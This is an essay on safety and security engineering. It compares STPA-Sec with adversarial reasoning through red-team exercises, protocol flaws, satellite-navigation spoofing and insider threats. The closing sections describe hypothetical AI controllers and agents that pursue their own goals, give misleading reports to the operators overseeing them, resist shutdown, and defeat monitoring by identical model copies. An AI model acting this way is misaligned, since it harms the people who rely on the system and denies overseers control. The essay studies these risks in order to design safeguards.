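A red team is a group that plays the attacker, so it is a better judge of a defence than the people who designed it. In 2013 Young and Leveson promised a test of their method against red teams for the spring of 2014. No result seems to have appeared in print. The test may never have taken place, or its result may have stayed inside the organisations involved.

The nearest thing to it came twelve years later, from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026) had two teams compete over a swarm of AI-controlled drones that guards the perimeter of a base under one person's supervision. The blue team used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks and choose defences. The red team, which had only partial knowledge of the system, used a modified form of STPA-Sec to design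 attacks.

Both teams named the same four losses, which fits the view that a defender can list them without knowing the attacker. But Blue put deaths and injuries first and the loss of sensitive information last, while Red put sensitive information first. Their hazards also matched closely, except that Blue missed one, a drone that becomes uncontrollable.

Red then devised 21 attacks, of which 20 were relevant to the system. Blue had not anticipated 11 of the 21, and 10 succeeded at least in part. In one attack, Red disguised its troops as friendly forces, but this failed because Blue had given friendly forces tags that the drones could recognise. In another, the attackers wore patterns designed to hide them from the image-recognition model, and the organisers decided that only a practical trial could show whether this would work. A third exploited the fact that the drones left their route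 to investigate anything ambiguous. Red created ambiguous signals in one place and approached from another. Blue had no defence against this, and the attack succeeded.

Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec enables defenders to anticipate attacks. Blue anticipated 10 of the 21 attacks, but no third team analysed the same drones with STRIDE or with no method, so nobody can tell whether 10 is a good result. Red also worked from the same theory as Blue, and attackers who think differently might have found other weaknesses. The exercise is still the best evidence on this question, because different people invented the attacks and drew up the defence.

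### Adding the list to the last step

An analyst can accept these findings and still start from losses. The simplest reply to the critics is to keep the first three steps of STPA as they are and work through an attack checklist in the fourth. Sahay and colleagues themselves suggest using STRIDE in this way to find new loss scenarios. Liu and colleagues have already joined STRIDE to STPA-SafeSec to estimate risks for connected cars, according to *UniSTPA* (2025). Yun did something similar for a vehicle's control unit in *A Structured STPA-STRIDE Based Security Threat Modeling Framework* (2025), arguing that STPA-Sec fits poorly with the security frameworks companies already use.

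On the ship, four of the six kinds of attack translate directly into scenarios. In spoofing, a pump acts on a command its controller never sent. In tampering, the controller has a false water level. In denial of service, a command never arrives, and in elevation of privilege, an intruder can issue the command. All of these fit Thomas's four classes of scenario, so analysts can take ideas from the checklist without changing the method.

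Work on a related hazard analysis gives this some support. *SAFE and Secure* (Procter, Vasserman and Hatcliff, 2017) merges a model of what adversaries can do with the categories safety engineers use for faults. An analyst can then describe an error's effect on a component separately from its cause, and use the same list of effects for accidents and attacks.

Repudiation and information disclosure are harder to fit into the analysis, because neither produces an unsafe command when it happens. Stakeholders can name a leak as a loss in the first step, as the analysts of the digital key did. But if the leaking channel carries no command or feedback, like some of the data flows on the boat, the analyst has to add it to the diagram in the second step, and a checklist in the fourth step comes too late. A leak may also matter only later. Stuxnet recorded normal operation before it attacked, and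 an analyst looking for unsafe commands would find nothing wrong with the recording.

A defender with a limited budget has to decide which attacks to expect, and a checklist doesn't identify them either. Even the method's supporters describe the attacker when they set the task. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), a plan for securing an AI data centre, puts goals and losses first and classes "threat first" thinking as tactics, but its stated challenge specifies a nation-state as the enemy.

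The decoy attack on the drones fits STRIDE only loosely, as a kind of spoofing. The red team worked out how the defence would respond and exploited that response, without breaking into anything or altering any data. The drones investigated the ambiguous signals as their designers had intended.

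## Why an opponent who adapts differs from a disturbance

The red team beat the drones by predicting what they would do. A gust of wind or a failing motor can also pull a drone off its route, but only by chance would this happen at a time and place that helps an attacker. Security engineers have long held that this difference requires a different way of thinking, while proponents of STPA-Sec reply that designers can usually ignore it if they protect the right states. Which view is right in a given case depends on a condition that can be stated exactly.

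### Satan's computer

Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995), use cryptographic protocols to make the security engineers' case. These protocols are short exchanges of messages in which computers identify one another or agree on a key. Although most have only two to five messages, one flaw went unnoticed for twelve years and another for seventeen, the second in a protocol that Needham had designed with Schroeder.

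In that protocol, Alice wants to prove to Bob who she is. She sends him her name and a random number, encrypted so that only Bob can read them. Bob sends back her number and one of his own, encrypted so that only Alice can read them. She returns Bob's number, and he concludes that he is talking to Alice, since nobody else could have read it.

Suppose Alice starts an exchange with Charlie, another user of the same network. Charlie re-encrypts her first message and sends it to Bob. He can't read Bob's reply, so he forwards it to Alice, who takes it for Charlie's answer, decrypts it and sends him Bob's number. Charlie passes the number to Bob, who now believes that Charlie is Alice. Alice and Bob have followed every rule, and Charlie never had to break the encryption. Noise on the line might scramble these messages, but it would not relay them in the right order to the right people.

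Anderson and Needham contrast Murphy's computer, which goes wrong by accident, with Satan's, whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". The simple remedy for Charlie's trick was to name the parties to the exchange in the messages. Bob's encrypted reply would then carry Bob's name, which Charlie can't change, and Alice would see that the reply had not come from Charlie. This works whatever Charlie's motive, as Leveson would expect, but somebody had to think like Charlie to discover that the protocol needed it.

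### The jammer picks the landing

Heinz Wipf, an air navigation consultant, treats an attack on satellite navigation as a game in a chapter of Bieder and Pettersen Gould's *The Coupling of Safety and Security* (2020). One player is the crew of a rescue helicopter flying in poor visibility, with satellite navigation as their only source of position. The other is an attacker with a transmitter on the ground, who can jam the signal, rebroadcast it with a delay (meaconing), or send a convincing false one (spoofing). Meaconing equipment costs ten times as much as a jammer, and spoofing equipment a hundred times as much.

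Wipf gives typical figures for each phase of a flight.

| Phase | Duration | Height above the transmitter | How critical the signal is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff | 10 seconds | 50 metres | High |
| Departure | 5 minutes | 200 metres | Medium |
| Cruise | 45 minutes | 2,000 metres | Low |
| Approach | 5 minutes | 200 metres | Medium |
| Landing | 30 seconds | 20 metres | High |

If the signal failed at a random moment, it would fail during the landing less than once in a hundred times, but an attacker can choose the landing every time. Radio signals also weaken with the square of the distance, so a transmitter's signal is ten thousand times as strong at a helicopter 20 metres up as at one 2,000 metres up. The attacker can therefore use a weak transmitter, which is harder to detect.

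The crew can carry on, climb, accelerate, or do both. Wipf scores the game as zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss. In his matrix of gains, the attacker wins if the crew carry on, and otherwise the crew win. A crew who know they are under attack therefore have the advantage, although Wipf gives it to the attacker. The attacker's advantage is that the crew may not know. Jamming is easy to notice, but Wipf puts the chance of detecting meaconing or spoofing about a hundred times lower.

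The crew's best response, however, hardly depends on whether anyone meant them harm. *GNSS Interference in Rotorcraft Operations* (2026), from the European aviation regulator EASA, encourages helicopter pilots to treat every integrity warning as real and to switch to backups or visual navigation. This is also good advice when a receiver is faulty, but it helps only if there is a warning.

Wipf proposes distinguishing safety from security by counting players. A safety problem has no player, or one player facing an indifferent nature, and a security problem has two players who compete.

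### When intent adds nothing

A design has to survive a set of conditions E, which includes gusts, broken sensors, mistaken commands and combinations of these. It is adequate if the system stays out of hazardous states under every condition in E. If E already contains everything an adversary could do, an adequate design also withstands him, however long he has studied it. Reacting as he goes doesn't help him either, as long as E contains whole sequences of events, because he still ends up carrying out one of those sequences.

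An opponent's intent and intelligence don't matter when a constraint holds for every command a controller could send. The mechanical speed limiter for the centrifuges is meant to be such a constraint.

Control engineers have designed against an imaginary opponent for decades. In robust control, which deals with uncertain conditions, the designer wants a controller that performs acceptably under a whole family of disturbances. Başar and Bernhard (2008), in *A General Introduction to Minimax (H∞-Optimal) Designs*, describe the aim as keeping a performance index low under the disturbance that raises it most. This makes the problem a zero-sum game between the controller and the disturbance.

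The usual version scores the game as

J = ‖z‖² − γ²‖w‖²

Here z is the error in the system's behaviour, w is the disturbance, and the double bars mean total size over time. The designer chooses γ, and a smaller γ sets a stricter limit on the error. The designer looks for a controller that keeps J small even under the disturbance that makes J largest. If the controller keeps J at or below zero for every disturbance, the total size of the error is at most γ times that of the disturbance.

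The opponent here is only a mathematical device, since wind has no goals. *Disturbance Attenuation for Linear Systems Optimal Solutions and Nonlinear Control* credits Başar with a formulation in which the control moves first and the disturbance responds. The calculation therefore already allows for an enemy who has seen the controller, provided that he can act only through the disturbance input w and that the attenuation level γ is small enough for the largest w he can produce. An autopilot that holds its course against every gust up to a certain strength also holds it against a person who can push the aircraft no harder than that.

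An attacker who is real may break these conditions, and there are three common ways for this to happen.

### A list made from errors and weather

Sometimes E never included the attack. According to Wipf, a traditional safety assessment of the helicopter flights considers only human performance and technical failure. Such an assessment covers natural noise in the radio channel, and a receiver can handle much of that noise by filtering out whatever lies outside the channel. A spoofed signal lies inside the channel, so it passes the filter, and it has the same format as the real one.

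Anderson and Needham describe a large British bank that wanted its cash machines to work overnight while the central computers were busy. The bank wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip so that the machine could check it on the spot. Because nothing tied the PIN to the account, a criminal found that he could change the account number on his own card to somebody else's and withdraw that person's money with his own PIN. A worn strip might garble an account number, but it would be unlikely to produce one that a thief had picked.

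Comparing Autobrake's wheel speed with its inertial measurements helps prevent accidents because two independent faults seldom occur together, but an attacker can cause both at once.

The remedy is to enlarge E, as the added causes in STPA-Sec's last step and the STRIDE checklist both do. Cryptographers enlarge it as far as they can. Anderson and Needham assume that Charlie owns the network and can alter any message on it, so they don't need to guess what he wants. But a set that large is hard to search. By 1995 formal logics had found many flaws in protocols but still couldn't handle all of them. A designer who imagines an opponent is searching E for the member that breaks the design, which is useful even when he is wrong about the opponent.

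### Ten ledgers

Covering every condition would cost too much, so the designers of many defences leave out those they expect to occur rarely.

Suppose a firm keeps ten ledgers, and its auditors check the same eight every year and find whatever is wrong in them. If an honest bookkeeper makes one mistake, equally likely to be in any ledger, there is a 0.2 chance that it is in one of the two unchecked ledgers and escapes detection. A dishonest clerk who knows which two the auditors skip puts his false entry in one of those, so it always escapes. The audit is the same in both cases, but the 0.2 figure assumes that errors fall at random, and the clerk chooses where to put his entry.

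If the auditors now draw the eight ledgers at random each year, 9 of the 45 possible selections from the ten leave out any particular ledger. The clerk's entry therefore escapes the audit with probability 9/45, again 0.2, wherever he puts it.

| Audit | An honest mistake escapes | The clerk's false entry escapes |
|---|---|---|
| The same eight ledgers, and the clerk knows which | 0.2 | 1 |
| Eight at random, and the clerk knows only the method | 0.2 | 0.2 |
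| Eight at random, and the clerk sees the draw first | 0.2 | 1 |

No plan that checks eight of the ten ledgers can keep the chance of missing the fraud below 0.2 if the clerk knows the plan. Two ledgers always go unchecked, so the ten ledgers' chances of being skipped add up to 2, and at least one ledger's chance must be 0.2 or higher. The clerk will use the ledger most likely to be skipped.

The ledgers needn't be equally valuable. Suppose the clerk could take 5,000 dollars from one and 1,000 from each of the others. If the auditors are equally likely to skip any ledger, he can expect 1,000 dollars from the valuable one, a fifth of 5,000. If they skip it only about 4 percent of the time, and each of the others about 22 percent, he can expect about 217 dollars whichever he chooses. To set these rates, the auditors need to know what the firm could lose from each ledger, which is the kind of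 information an STPA analyst records in the first step, but they don't need to know the clerk's motives.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, found the same error in American counter-terrorism planning. They were answering Ezell and colleagues, who had argued that experts can assign a probability to an attack in fundamentally the same way as to an engineering failure. Brown and Cox imagine experts who rank five attacks from most to least likely, and an attacker who has read the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they may be too unlikely to work. He carries out the third, so the attacks the experts ranked most likely have no chance of happening.

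Keeping the ranking secret doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can do his own research. In another of their examples, plan A has a 30 percent chance of success and plan B a 60 percent chance, and a successful attack on an undefended target kills a million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, cutting the deaths from a successful attack there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, cutting the deaths at either to 200,000. B looks like the attacker's obvious choice, so a defender following a conventional analysis puts everything into defending B.

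But the attacker may be able to find out beforehand whether B will work. If it will, which happens six times in ten, he attacks B. Otherwise he attacks A and succeeds 30 percent of the time. Defending B alone then saves 540,000 lives on average, and defending both saves 576,000. The difference between the two defenses is much larger if the attacker can investigate both plans. On Brown and Cox's assumptions about which he would choose, the expected deaths are 342,000 with B alone defended and 144,000 with both.

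Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, reach a more general result with a mathematical model of several sites and a limited budget. The best policy against chance is to concentrate the money on the sites where it does the most good, but against an opponent who chooses where to attack, it is better to spread the money to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites.

The frequency of attacks also changes when opponents do. In 2020 Wipf asked why attacks on satellite navigation with elaborate electronics were so rare, and suggested that attackers needed the service themselves. The GPS Spoofing Workgroup (2024) counted about 1,500 spoofed flights a day, up from 300 earlier that year. In *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference Jamming and Spoofing* (2026), CANSO, the association of air navigation providers, dates the rapid rise in intentional interference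 from late 2023 and reports thousands of interference events a day. A defence sized for the 2020 rate would have been badly inadequate within four years, although the radio technology had hardly changed.

### When the adversary changes the defence

An adversary may also be able to change the design after engineers have tested it. When a satellite television customer stopped paying, the broadcaster sent the decoder an over-the-air command to disable the customer's card. In the "Kentucky Fried Chip" hack, attackers replaced a microcontroller inside the decoder with one that blocked this command. This worked because the broadcaster hadn't encrypted the command. Anderson and Needham report that attacks on pay television cost the industry hundreds of millions of pounds.

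A design can pass the test for every e in E and still fail here, because the test covered the decoder as the manufacturer built it, and the one in the customer's home was different. Stuxnet similarly rewrote the maximum frequency setting in the centrifuges' converters. Natural events such as lightning can also damage defences, but they don't target the one chip that carries the disabling message.

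An adversary can sometimes turn a defence to his own use without altering it. In the Wide Mouthed Frog protocol, a server passes a temporary key from one user to another and stamps it with the current time, so that the key soon expires. If an attacker sends the server's own message back to it, posing as the user who received it, the server stamps the key with a new time. By repeating this, he can keep the key valid until he has a chance to steal one of the users' smartcards.

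In principle, designers can repair the test by treating every part of the defence that the adversary can reach as a condition in E. The design must then avoid hazardous states even with a hostile chip in the decoder, so it has to rely on the parts the adversary can't reach. If he can reach every part, no design is adequate.

Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, tells engineers to imagine an intelligent and malicious adversary "inside your system", constantly trying new ways to subvert it. To apply the repaired test, they must also specify what this adversary can touch and what he can find out. These details are part of a threat model, but they leave out his motive. Engineers need to specify them whether the adversary is a clerk with access to the auditors' files or an AI agent that adapts to its safeguards.

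### Laracy's objection to games

Laracy's MIT thesis, *A Systems-Theoretic Security Model for Large Scale, Complex Systems* (2007), written under Leveson's supervision, extended STAMP to security and applied it to American air transport. He took this approach partly because he thought existing methods rested on unsuitable assumptions. Those methods included game theory, which looks like the natural tool for security if adversaries are players.

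He accepts that "the threat is adaptive" but disputes the calculations. He quotes the risk researcher Vicki Bier on why the usual way of ranking safety improvements fails against attackers. A fifth of the cost often buys about four fifths of the benefit against accidents, but it may buy much less against an attacker, who can move to a component that nobody has strengthened.

Game theory assumes that players are rational and know a good deal about each other, but psychologists have shown that people's judgments often depart from the rational model. The usual solution is for a zero-sum game between two players, but a terrorist and a government do not put the same value on a failed attack. Many models also assume that each extra dollar of defence buys a little less safety than the one before. This assumption makes the best budget easy to find, but it is false for all-or-nothing decisions such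 as moving a building.

Laracy also distrusts the numbers in the games. One study he discusses compared four smallpox vaccination policies with no attack, one attack or several attacks. It needed a cost for each of the twelve combinations, including a price for a human life (2.86 million dollars, the US Department of Transportation's figure), and experts had to guess how likely each kind of attack was under each policy. Laracy argues that such estimates come from the same risk assessments whose methods he has already rejected, so the game has the same faults. He grants that a game can still help to frame a problem when the payoffs are imprecise.

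These are good objections to using a game to predict what an attacker will do, but they are much weaker against using one to find a defence whose worst outcome is tolerable. The random audit doesn't require a rational clerk, because one who picks his ledger by superstition has the same 0.2 probability of escaping as any other. It also doesn't matter that the game isn't really zero-sum. If the auditors enter the firm's own losses, the result is a ceiling on the expected loss that holds even if the clerk wants something other than the firm's money. And the audit involves 45 separate choices, with no smooth curve of diminishing returns.

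Laracy's criticism holds for prediction, and Wipf's suggestion that attackers would spare a service they need themselves is a fair example. Nobody checked the attackers' payoffs, and the attacks came. Brown and Cox also only partly answer the objection about invented numbers. They recommend choosing the defence that does best in the worst case across all the attack probabilities consistent with what the defender knows. The defender then doesn't need a single guess about the attacker, but somebody still has to estimate the deaths. If the attacker in their example can't do any useful research, he attacks B, and the cautious choice of defending both targets leads to 120,000 expected deaths, compared with 60,000 for defending B alone.

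Researchers have continued to build game-theoretic models of the systems that Laracy considered least suitable for them. Zhu and Başar (2024), in *Revisiting Game-Theoretic Control in Socio-Technical Networks*, apply these models to networks of people and machines, including to manage misinformation. The models' popularity doesn't show that their payoffs are right.

His point about what each side knows is the hardest to answer, because the random audit works only if the clerk doesn't learn the draw before he makes his entry. Laracy's thesis contains a real case. Bogdan Dzakovic served on the red teams that tested airport security for the US Federal Aviation Administration before September 2001. He testified that the teams got through up to 90 percent of the time, and that the agency then began announcing in advance when the "undercover" tests would take place and what they would check. Airport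 staff with that notice, like a clerk who knew the draw, could prepare for the test and relax afterwards.

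## Where the analysis places the adversary

An adversary's position largely determines what he can access and learn. A clerk in the accounts department may be able to read the auditors' files, but a stranger with a radio transmitter can't. None of STPA-Sec's four steps requires the analyst to record the attacker's position, so readers have to infer the method's assumptions from its authors' remarks and examples.

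### Inside and outside in the method's own texts

In 2014 Young and Leveson advised analysts to concentrate on the design of their own system before trying to identify "potential external threats". They mention insiders once, arguing that an analyst who controls the system's vulnerabilities also stops threats that nobody has identified, "such as insiders", because the source of a disruption doesn't matter.

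This treats the insider as a gap in the defender's knowledge. But an insider is usually dangerous because of his access, such as a password or a reason to be in the building. A defender can list who has that access without suspecting anyone in particular.

The missile crew in the example are honest, and they fire on a friendly aircraft because an enemy has deceived them with a false identification. An officer who knew the aircraft was friendly could deliberately give the same command, and a better identification system would not stop him.

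Leveson went further in her 2020 chapter of the collection by Bieder and Pettersen Gould, writing that security breaches can start inside a system and that keeping hostile people out of connected systems has proved virtually impossible. A designer who accepts this should expect an attacker among the system's components.

Her brake example doesn't follow this up. To include security, the analyst asks how an adversary could inject, spoof, tamper with, intercept or disclose information, which are all things an attacker does to a message. The adversarial causes she adds therefore act on the wheel-speed signal, the sensor's power supply or a command on its way to the brakes. The example never considers a compromised brake computer or a disloyal crew member.

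The handbook leaves more room for an adversary inside the system. It has analysts ask whether an adversary could have introduced a flaw into a controller's decision rules, which covers corrupted controllers, and its diagrams do not assume that a lower box obeys a higher one. An analyst can therefore include a component that works against the system, although the published brake example has none.

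In *If it is not (cyber) secure, it is not safe*, StJohn-Green and Wetherill (2019) find that the safety calculations of industrial plants assume that the people who work with the control system are "honest and well-intentioned". STPA's brake example makes the same assumption.

### The case of a system that attacks itself

Wipf, whose helicopter crew faced a jammer, sorts the two fields by asking where harm starts and where it ends.

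| Source of the harm | Harm to the system | Harm to the environment |
|---|---|---|
| The system | No entry | Safety |
| The environment | Security | No entry |

Wipf remarks that two cells remain unaddressed. One covers the environment harming itself, which is hardly a designer's concern. The other would cover a dishonest pilot or a hostile brake computer. He evidently knows that such threats exist, because his system diagram shows threats and hazards on both sides of the boundary.

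His count of players has the same difficulty. He assigns a purely machine-to-machine interaction to safety because it has no players, "unless artificial intelligence is actively involved". On his principle, a program that competed with the rest of the system would count as a player, so the problem would move from safety to security even though nobody outside the system had interfered with it.

The two-way division between safety and security is still in use. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) proposes separate Chinese terms for them because the word *anquan* covers both. It explains safety as concerning harm that a system does to its environment, and security as concerning harm that the environment does to a system. It lists STPA-Sec among the methods that join the two, because a security event can become a safety accident. A component that works against its own system fits neither category.

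Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010), in *The SEMA referential framework*, offer a finer classification. They reviewed existing definitions of safety and security and found that these rest on two distinctions, whether a risk arises in the system or its environment and whether it is malicious or accidental. SEMA is named for the initials of these four terms. They mapped the definitions used in the power grid, nuclear generation and telecommunications onto the framework and found inconsistencies and overlaps between the sectors. According to Paul (2016), in *Recommendations for Security and Safety Co-engineering*, a survey of research on combining the two fields, the framework grew to include six narrower notions, one for each combination of the risk's direction and whether it is malicious or accidental.

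| Direction of the harm | Malicious | Accidental |
|---|---|---|
| Environment to system | Defence | Robustness |
| System to environment | Safeguards | Containment ability |
| System to itself | Self-protection | Reliability |

In SEMA's grid of six, the case that Wipf leaves blank is called self-protection. Karanikas (2018), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Safety and Security*, nevertheless criticises SEMA for neglecting malicious agents within a system and accidents that begin in the environment, such as the one at the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011. He describes the framework as a simple pair, in which malicious risks come from the environment and accidental ones from the system. His criticism is fair against that pair, but the grid of six includes both of his cases, although it gives no instructions for analysing them.

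The cell an adversary belongs to also depends on where the analyst draws the system boundary. A pilot is part of the environment for the company that makes the brake computer, but part of the system for the airline, which hires, trains and can dismiss him. An analyst who distrusts a component can therefore move it outside the boundary in the analysis and treat everything it might do as a worst-case condition that the design must survive. But nobody can then rely on that component as a safeguard, and an airline can't run on the assumption that its pilots contribute nothing.

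### Four positions on an aircraft's brakes

An attacker with no connection to the aircraft could pour oil on the runway before it lands. The list of unsafe commands stays the same, because failing to brake is as unsafe on oil as on water. The loss scenario is a variation on one that Leveson already includes, in which the brakes come on and the wheels slide, except that the attacker chooses the time and place. The analysis covers this attack as long as the engineers' worst case included a surface as slippery as the attacker can make it.

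STPA-Sec's examples place the attacker on a link between two components, where the attacker can forge, alter, delay or block what passes along it. The list of unsafe commands again stays the same, because each entry gives a command and the context that makes it unsafe, whatever the cause. The new loss scenarios are the adversary causes that Leveson adds. Every controller is still trying to stop the aircraft, so accurate information helps if it gets to any controller that can still operate the brakes.

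The list of unsafe control actions can grow when the attacker captures a component, for instance by replacing the program in the brake computer. The existing entries still apply, since the four forms of unsafe control action cover any command the computer was meant to send. But the captured computer may also be able to do things that the engineers never thought of as commands, such as writing to other computers on the same network. StJohn-Green and Wetherill point out that an attack can add capabilities the system never had, as when somebody plugs in a USB device that opens a wireless connection to the outside world. Each new capability adds an arrow to the control structure, with its own unsafe commands to list.

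Loss scenarios can also combine. StJohn-Green and Wetherill imagine pumps that are commanded to set up oscillations while the sensors misread. A captured brake computer could release the brakes while reporting normal braking to the crew. An analyst who considers only accidents might treat these as two independent faults that would almost never coincide.

The remaining case is a component with aims of its own. Autobrake has none, so suppose a manufacturer replaces it with a program that learned its job by trial and reward, and that training left it with the aim of keeping brake wear low. After a landing on a short runway, it releases the brakes early because it expects the pilots to notice and brake manually. Its process model is accurate about the speed, the length of runway left and what pilots usually do.

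The command is already on the list, as the case where Autobrake releases the brakes before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed, but the loss scenario is new. Leveson's added question, how an adversary could affect the information, does not reveal the scenario because the information is correct and nobody has interfered with it. The analyst has to ask instead what end state the controller is trying to reach, and in which contexts an unsafe command would help it get there. Thomas's first class of scenario, in which the controller gives an unsafe command despite correct information, can include that question.

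Karanikas observes that people in many accidents acted deliberately and were found to be wrong only afterwards, so he would sort events by whether somebody intended the outcome. A program that releases an aircraft's brakes early to reduce brake wear does not aim to cause a crash, so by that test an aircraft that runs off the end of the runway as a result has had a safety accident. But the program will keep releasing the brakes early even after engineers have corrected every sensor, and if they block that method, it may find another way to reduce wear. It behaves like an adversary but lacks the malice that SEMA's grid uses to define one.

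The program's reports need analysis too. STPA applies its four forms only to commands, and treats feedback as a possible cause of another controller's mistake. Suppose the program has learned that pilots take over whenever it predicts a long stopping distance, and so it predicts a shorter one. The report then works as a command to the pilots. An analyst could add it to the list of commands and ask when giving, withholding or delaying it would lead to a hazard.

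The safeguards differ more between the four positions than the list of unsafe commands does.

| Safeguard | Oil on the runway | Attacker on a link | Captured brake computer | Brake computer with its own aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components authenticate their messages | No effect | Stops forged messages but not blocked ones | Fails, because the computer holds valid keys | Fails, because the messages are genuine |
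| The computer compares wheel speed with inertial measurements | Reveals the skid | Works unless the attacker falsifies both | Fails, because the attacker controls the comparison | Fails, because the computer already knows the speed |
| Three computers run the same program and vote | No effect | Fails if all three receive the same false signal | Works until the attacker captures a second one | Fails, because all three have the same aim |
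| Engineers reinstall the approved program | No effect | No effect | Removes the attacker's program | Restores the same aim |
| The crew brake by hand through a direct hydraulic line | Works as far as the tyres grip | Works | Works if the crew notice in time | Works if the crew notice in time |

Checking that a component is authentic does not help when the authentic component is the problem. Engineers can in principle detect a captured computer because it differs from the approved one, but the brake-saving program would pass the check because it is the approved program.

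StJohn-Green and Wetherill describe a real attack on a Triconex safety system, which shuts an industrial process down when it becomes dangerous and uses triple redundancy to check its own integrity. The attackers appear to have made a mistake that set off this check. At least one vendor has since advised customers not to leave such systems permanently connected to the control network. The check exposed the attackers because their changes made the redundant copies disagree. It would not detect an unwanted aim shared by all three copies of a program, because the copies would still agree.

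The direct hydraulic line lets the crew brake without going through the computer, so it works whether an attacker has taken over the computer or the computer is pursuing an aim of its own. But the crew must first notice the problem, and much of what they know about the brakes comes from the computer. Pilots can at least feel that an aircraft is not slowing down. An operator in a distant control room has no such independent source of information unless someone installs one, like the analogue gauge Leveson wanted for the centrifuges.

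### When the component is a person

Employees are components of a company's systems, and they have always had aims of their own. StJohn-Green and Wetherill imagine a disgruntled employee who wants a storage tank to overflow. He has to defeat both the system that controls the level and the separate safety system that should stop the flow. They think this would be relatively simple for somebody who knows the equipment and can reach the instruments.

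The two layers are no longer independent once one person has access to both. In STPA's terms, the employee is a controller of the instruments, and one of his unsafe commands is to bypass the high-level alarm while the tank is filling. The analysis would list the same unsafe command for a tired technician who forgot to restore the alarm after a test. A control-room display of every bypassed alarm would help in both cases, provided the employee can't alter it. A clearer test procedure would help only against forgetting.

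Karanikas gives two real cases. One is Germanwings flight 9525, which the co-pilot deliberately crashed into the French Alps in March 2015, killing all 150 people on board. When the captain left the cockpit, the co-pilot locked the door and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. An ordinary hazard analysis would include the command "the crew select an altitude below the terrain", with causes such as a typing error or a misread chart. The usual remedies give the pilot better information. The aircraft's ground warning sounded before the impact, but the co-pilot already knew he was about to hit the ground.

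Airlines had strengthened cockpit doors after the attacks of September 2001 to keep hijackers out. The designers had assumed the adversary would be in the cabin, but this door locked the captain out and protected an adversary at the controls. Karanikas cites Dahlstrom and Dekker, who had named the locked cockpit door in 2008 as a point where safety and security can conflict. Karanikas finds it strange that investigators treated the crash as a safety event, but the sequence required no intruder, forged message or broken part.

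After the crash, many airlines required two people in the cockpit at all times. This rule works like the direct hydraulic line, since the second person can see what the pilot is doing and can open the door without his consent. It doesn't require anyone to guess which pilot is dangerous, so it fits Young and Leveson's advice to control the vulnerable state. But someone first had to think of a pilot as the adversary, and STPA-Sec's questions about forged and blocked signals would not have prompted that.

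The rule also assumes that the two people do not share an aim. In Karanikas's other case, the 1984 assassination of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi, the killers were two of her own bodyguards. Both were part of the system that protected her, and because they shared an aim, neither was a check on the other.

### AI models as insiders

An AI model that works inside a company can also be an insider. If it handles email and payments, it holds permissions, as a clerk does, and a firewall does not stop it from misusing them. A company that sees the model as an insider has to ask what the model can access and who is monitoring it.

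Such a model can do harm by making a mistake, or because an outsider has taken control of it, as with the captured brake computer. It can also do harm by competently pursuing its own aim. Remedies for mistakes and takeovers can miss this third case. Better instructions reduce mistakes and tighter access control makes a takeover harder, but neither changes what the model is trying to achieve.

The ability to halt the model is useful in all three cases for the same reason as the hydraulic line. It acts on the model's behaviour and can be used without knowing what went wrong. It also depends on the same two conditions. The person must notice in time without relying on the model's account of its work, and the model must be unable to disable the switch.

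Companies' experience with human insiders is a poorer guide to using one AI model to check another. Two pilots or two auditors are usually unlikely to be dishonest in the same way. If a company uses one copy of a model to supervise another, both have the same training, so an unwanted aim in the first is probably in the second too. Using a different model or a person as the checker makes a shared aim less likely, although two models trained on similar data and rewards may still have more in common than two pilots who have never met.

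## Analyses that place an AI agent with its own goals inside the system

The brake-saving program was an invented case, but since 2025 several researchers have applied STPA to the kinds of AI agent that companies use or plan to use. Three of their analyses allow for a misaligned agent, which belongs in the last of the four positions on the aircraft. The analyses give the agent different roles in the control loop, and its role affects which dangers an analyst notices.

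### An AI under a human controller

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, wanted to give the operators of AI systems a structured list of the ways they can lose control. Their control structure is a simple loop in which a human controller, such as an employee of the company that provides the AI service, supervises a process that contains the AI. The human sends commands through an actuator and receives information through a sensor, and can change the AI's instructions, install a new version or shut it down. For each part of the loop, Barrett and colleagues asked how an advanced AI could make it fail. They compiled the answers into a table of prompts for the last step of STPA, which analysts can use to consider AI in the same way that the guide words in the battery study helped them consider attackers.

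Barrett and colleagues explain the table using an entry about an AI whose goals differ from those its designer intended and its controller assumes. This AI obeys a command only when the command supports its own goals or doesn't interfere with them. The human commits the unsafe control action by not using the kill switch or by letting the AI run for too long. The table lists the cause as "controller process model failure".

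This classification puts the flaw in the human's beliefs. An operator whose commands have so far happened to suit the AI's goals has seen only obedience, and reasonably concludes that the AI is obedient. The Mars Polar Lander's software had the same kind of flaw. The classification is useful because operators can improve what they believe and how they test it. Designers may have rewarded a goal so close to the intended one that no test distinguished them, or training may have produced a goal that nobody rewarded. Operators may also overestimate or underestimate what the AI can do.

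Even when the operator learns the truth and presses the kill switch, the AI keeps running if being switched off conflicts with its goals and the switch works only with its cooperation. In Thomas's scheme, this belongs to a different class of scenario, in which the process receives nothing unsafe but still misbehaves. Barrett and colleagues cover it, because the same AI also appears in their discussion of the controlled process, and another row of the table has an AI that resists shutdown. But an analyst who followed only the example entry would recommend better tests of the AI's goals and overlook the need for a switch that works without the AI's cooperation.

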